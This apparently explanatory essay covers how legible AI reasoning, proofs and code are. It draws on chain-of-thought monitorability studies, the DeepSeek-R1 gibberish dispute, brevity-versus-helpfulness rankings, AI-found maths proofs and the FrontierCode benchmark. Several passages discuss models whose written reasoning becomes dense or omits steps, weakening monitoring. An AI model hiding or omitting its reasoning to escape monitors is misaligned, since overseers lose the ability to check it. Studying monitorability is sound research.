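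Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Researchers usually ask another language model to score how legible this reasoning is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses separate scores, each out of 4, for legibility and coverage, which is whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer. To test the judge model, the researchers steadily degraded a clear piece of reasoning, either by replacing explanations with flowery language, then nonsense, then random characters, or by deleting steps. The scores fell as expected, which shows that the judge can detect crude damage, but real reasoning may become hard to follow in subtler ways.

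A dispute about DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, shows how easily tests of legibility can mislead. An early experiment found that R1 often lapsed into gibberish on graduate-level science questions. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with the same code but a different company running the model. GPT-4o scored R1's reasoning on three attempts at each of 100 questions, with higher scores for less legible text. The average was about 2.3, and no attempt scored above 5. Three attempts scored 5, one of them partly because it used chemical notation that might confuse readers who didn't know it, though a chemist could presumably read it.

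A badly configured server probably caused the gibberish, and the researcher who ran the first experiment found this explanation convincing. The model also gave better answers when its reasoning was readable. On the questions where the earlier text had been most garbled, the new version was wrong 48% of the time, far less often than the old one. The garbled text was therefore not a more efficient way to reach the right answer. It might still have been better than no reasoning, which neither experiment tested.

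The reasoning of some OpenAI models does seem to have become less readable. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports that OpenAI's o3 typically begins its reasoning on these questions in odd but readable shorthand, which soon becomes close to nonsense. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that this behaviour has been difficult to reproduce in open models. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce unreadable reasoning, but R1 shows that it doesn't always do so.

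Even fluent reasoning can be hard to interpret. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) measured how well annotators agreed when labelling reasoning from two versions of the same Qwen3 model, one trained to reason at length and one not. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.29 for the reasoning version and 0.15 for the other. A revised labelling scheme raised these to 0.48 and 0.19. Training to reason seems to have made this model's text easier to classify, but the study was small, with only 34 responses from each version.

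Outsiders can't easily run such tests on the leading commercial models, because their developers usually show only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of its earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language. This is closer to what the noise argument predicts, although experts can learn jargon, unlike noise. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that testers found the new models clearer communicators, but this may describe what the models write to users and not their reasoning.

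OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve, partly because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. The text they do write could then be clear but still omit much of their reasoning.

### What shorter reasoning leaves out

Reasoning can be short and free of repetition but give a reader nothing to check, as in "The answer is 5". Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, therefore measured how much a model's reasoning helps a weaker reader. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. They then gave two small language models increasingly long opening portions of each piece and recorded how often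 the small models could finish the problem correctly. The reasoning's helpfulness score is the average across these portions.

Here are six of the models, with rank 1 for the shortest or most helpful reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
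| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a weak negative correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness, which hardly changed when they allowed for length. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and also the most helpful. Across the published ranks of all 12 models, helpfulness has a correlation of about −0.17 with accuracy and about −0.8 with brevity. Brevity therefore seems to reduce helpfulness to these readers more than capability does.

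Some of this is unsurprising, because a longer text gives the small model more information. The 12 models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what a length penalty would do to any one of them. A better test would train copies of one model with different length penalties and give their reasoning to the same readers, including people.

Developers have reasons to shorten their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, advertises better results from fewer output tokens. Roytburg and colleagues warn that in the extreme case, a model would write down only what it could not work out internally, leaving out steps that a weaker reader needs. That reader would face an argument with missing steps rather than a complete argument in a code that looks like noise.

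### Proofs that people can learn from

Mathematicians have long distinguished proofs that only show a statement is true from proofs that also show why. A formal proof spells out every inference so that a program such as Lean can check it. Anthropic reports that its 5.2 models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Some formal proofs are very hard to read, such as the 7,000 lines about the busy beaver candidate Skelet #17, but this is largely because they are so detailed rather than densely packed. People had also explained the argument for Fermat's Last Theorem to one another before the models formalised it.

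AI systems can also find short proofs that experts admire. The best-known example is Erdős problem 1196, a conjecture from 1966 about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. For example, 4, 6 and 9 form a primitive set. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, state the conjecture as follows. If every member of a primitive set A is at least x, then

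Σ 1/(n log n) ≤ 1 + o(1),

where the sum is over all n in A, and o(1) is an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows.

GPT-5.4 Pro proved this in less than a page, according to Physics World. The idea can be restated as a random walk that only goes down. Each step divides the current number n by one of the prime powers that divide it, choosing each power of a prime p with probability log p / log n. From 12, for example, the walk has a 28% chance of dividing by 2, a 28% chance of dividing by 4, and a 44% chance of dividing by 3. The probabilities add up to 1 because the logarithms of a number's prime factors add up to the logarithm of the number.

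Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the walk starts from a suitably chosen random number that is large enough, its chance of visiting a given large number n is close to 1/(n log n), which gives the bound.

The mathematician Jared Lichtman called the result a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Terence Tao suggested in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that the problem may have been easier than expected and that people had "some kind of mental block". Here, optimisation for a correct answer produced a shorter and more illuminating argument than experts had managed. Its brevity depends on what the reader knows, since someone unfamiliar with logarithms or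 prime factors would need a much longer version.

This proof is not typical, because experts noticed it for its quality. 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, quotes the mathematician Sang-il Oum as saying that more and more non-specialists are using language models to write papers about small problems, and that these papers are often very hard to read. Some of the writers do not understand the mathematics themselves, so they cannot improve the explanation.

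*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When people solve a famous problem, mathematicians usually spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until it can appear in a textbook. The medallists complain that companies rush to announce AI solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, identify the new ideas or cite earlier work.

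A week later, more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, already takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects that interpreting an AI proof may take many people, as it sometimes does for human proofs.

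The two sides disagree about how much this matters, but neither claims that AI proofs are impossible to understand. The medallists complain mainly about time and effort. If AI systems produce proofs faster than people can simplify them, most could go unread even if each was as clear as the proof for problem 1196. Legibility, as used here, depends partly on how much time readers have, so this would be a loss of legibility, though compression would not be the cause.

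### Code that maintainers would accept

Kirchner and colleagues illustrate their concern about legibility with a hypothetical superhuman AI that sacrifices clarity for speed or brevity in the code it writes. So far, most complaints about AI-written software have been about other problems.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark based on whether maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, would accept a change. Maintainers have to deal with a change after it has passed its tests. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading covers correctness, the quality of any new tests, whether the change stays within its scope, and whether it follows the project's style. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an AI agent works alone on a real problem and is then graded using hidden tests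 and a list of criteria written by maintainers.

Some of the criteria catch faults that ordinary tests would miss. Hyrax (2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 mixed two ways of printing warnings. Both made the program behave the same, but only one followed the project's convention. The benchmark also runs the agent's new tests on the original, faulty code, because tests that pass there can't be testing for the fault.

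Cognition released version 2.0 of its FrontierCode benchmark in October 2026. A score on this kind of benchmark combines bugs with problems of style and scope, so it doesn't show how often working code was too hard to read. To measure that, the graders would have to count the changes that passed every test and failed only the readability criteria.

The faults people describe usually involve too much text. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for developers whose coding agent repeats existing code instead of merging it. Scientific Python's guide for contributors calls AI-written summaries of code changes verbose and "a chore to read". Repetition is redundancy that a perfectly efficient program would lack, so these models are not close to the limit that the noise argument describes.

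Models also have little reason to approach optimal compression when they write ordinary software, because a few extra lines take almost no extra storage or running time. AlphaDev, which was rewarded for short, fast sorting routines, removed a check that would have made the code easier to follow. Training with a prover-verifier game made maths solutions easier to read, so developers who reward readability can expect more readable code too. That would not make the model's own weights any easier to read.
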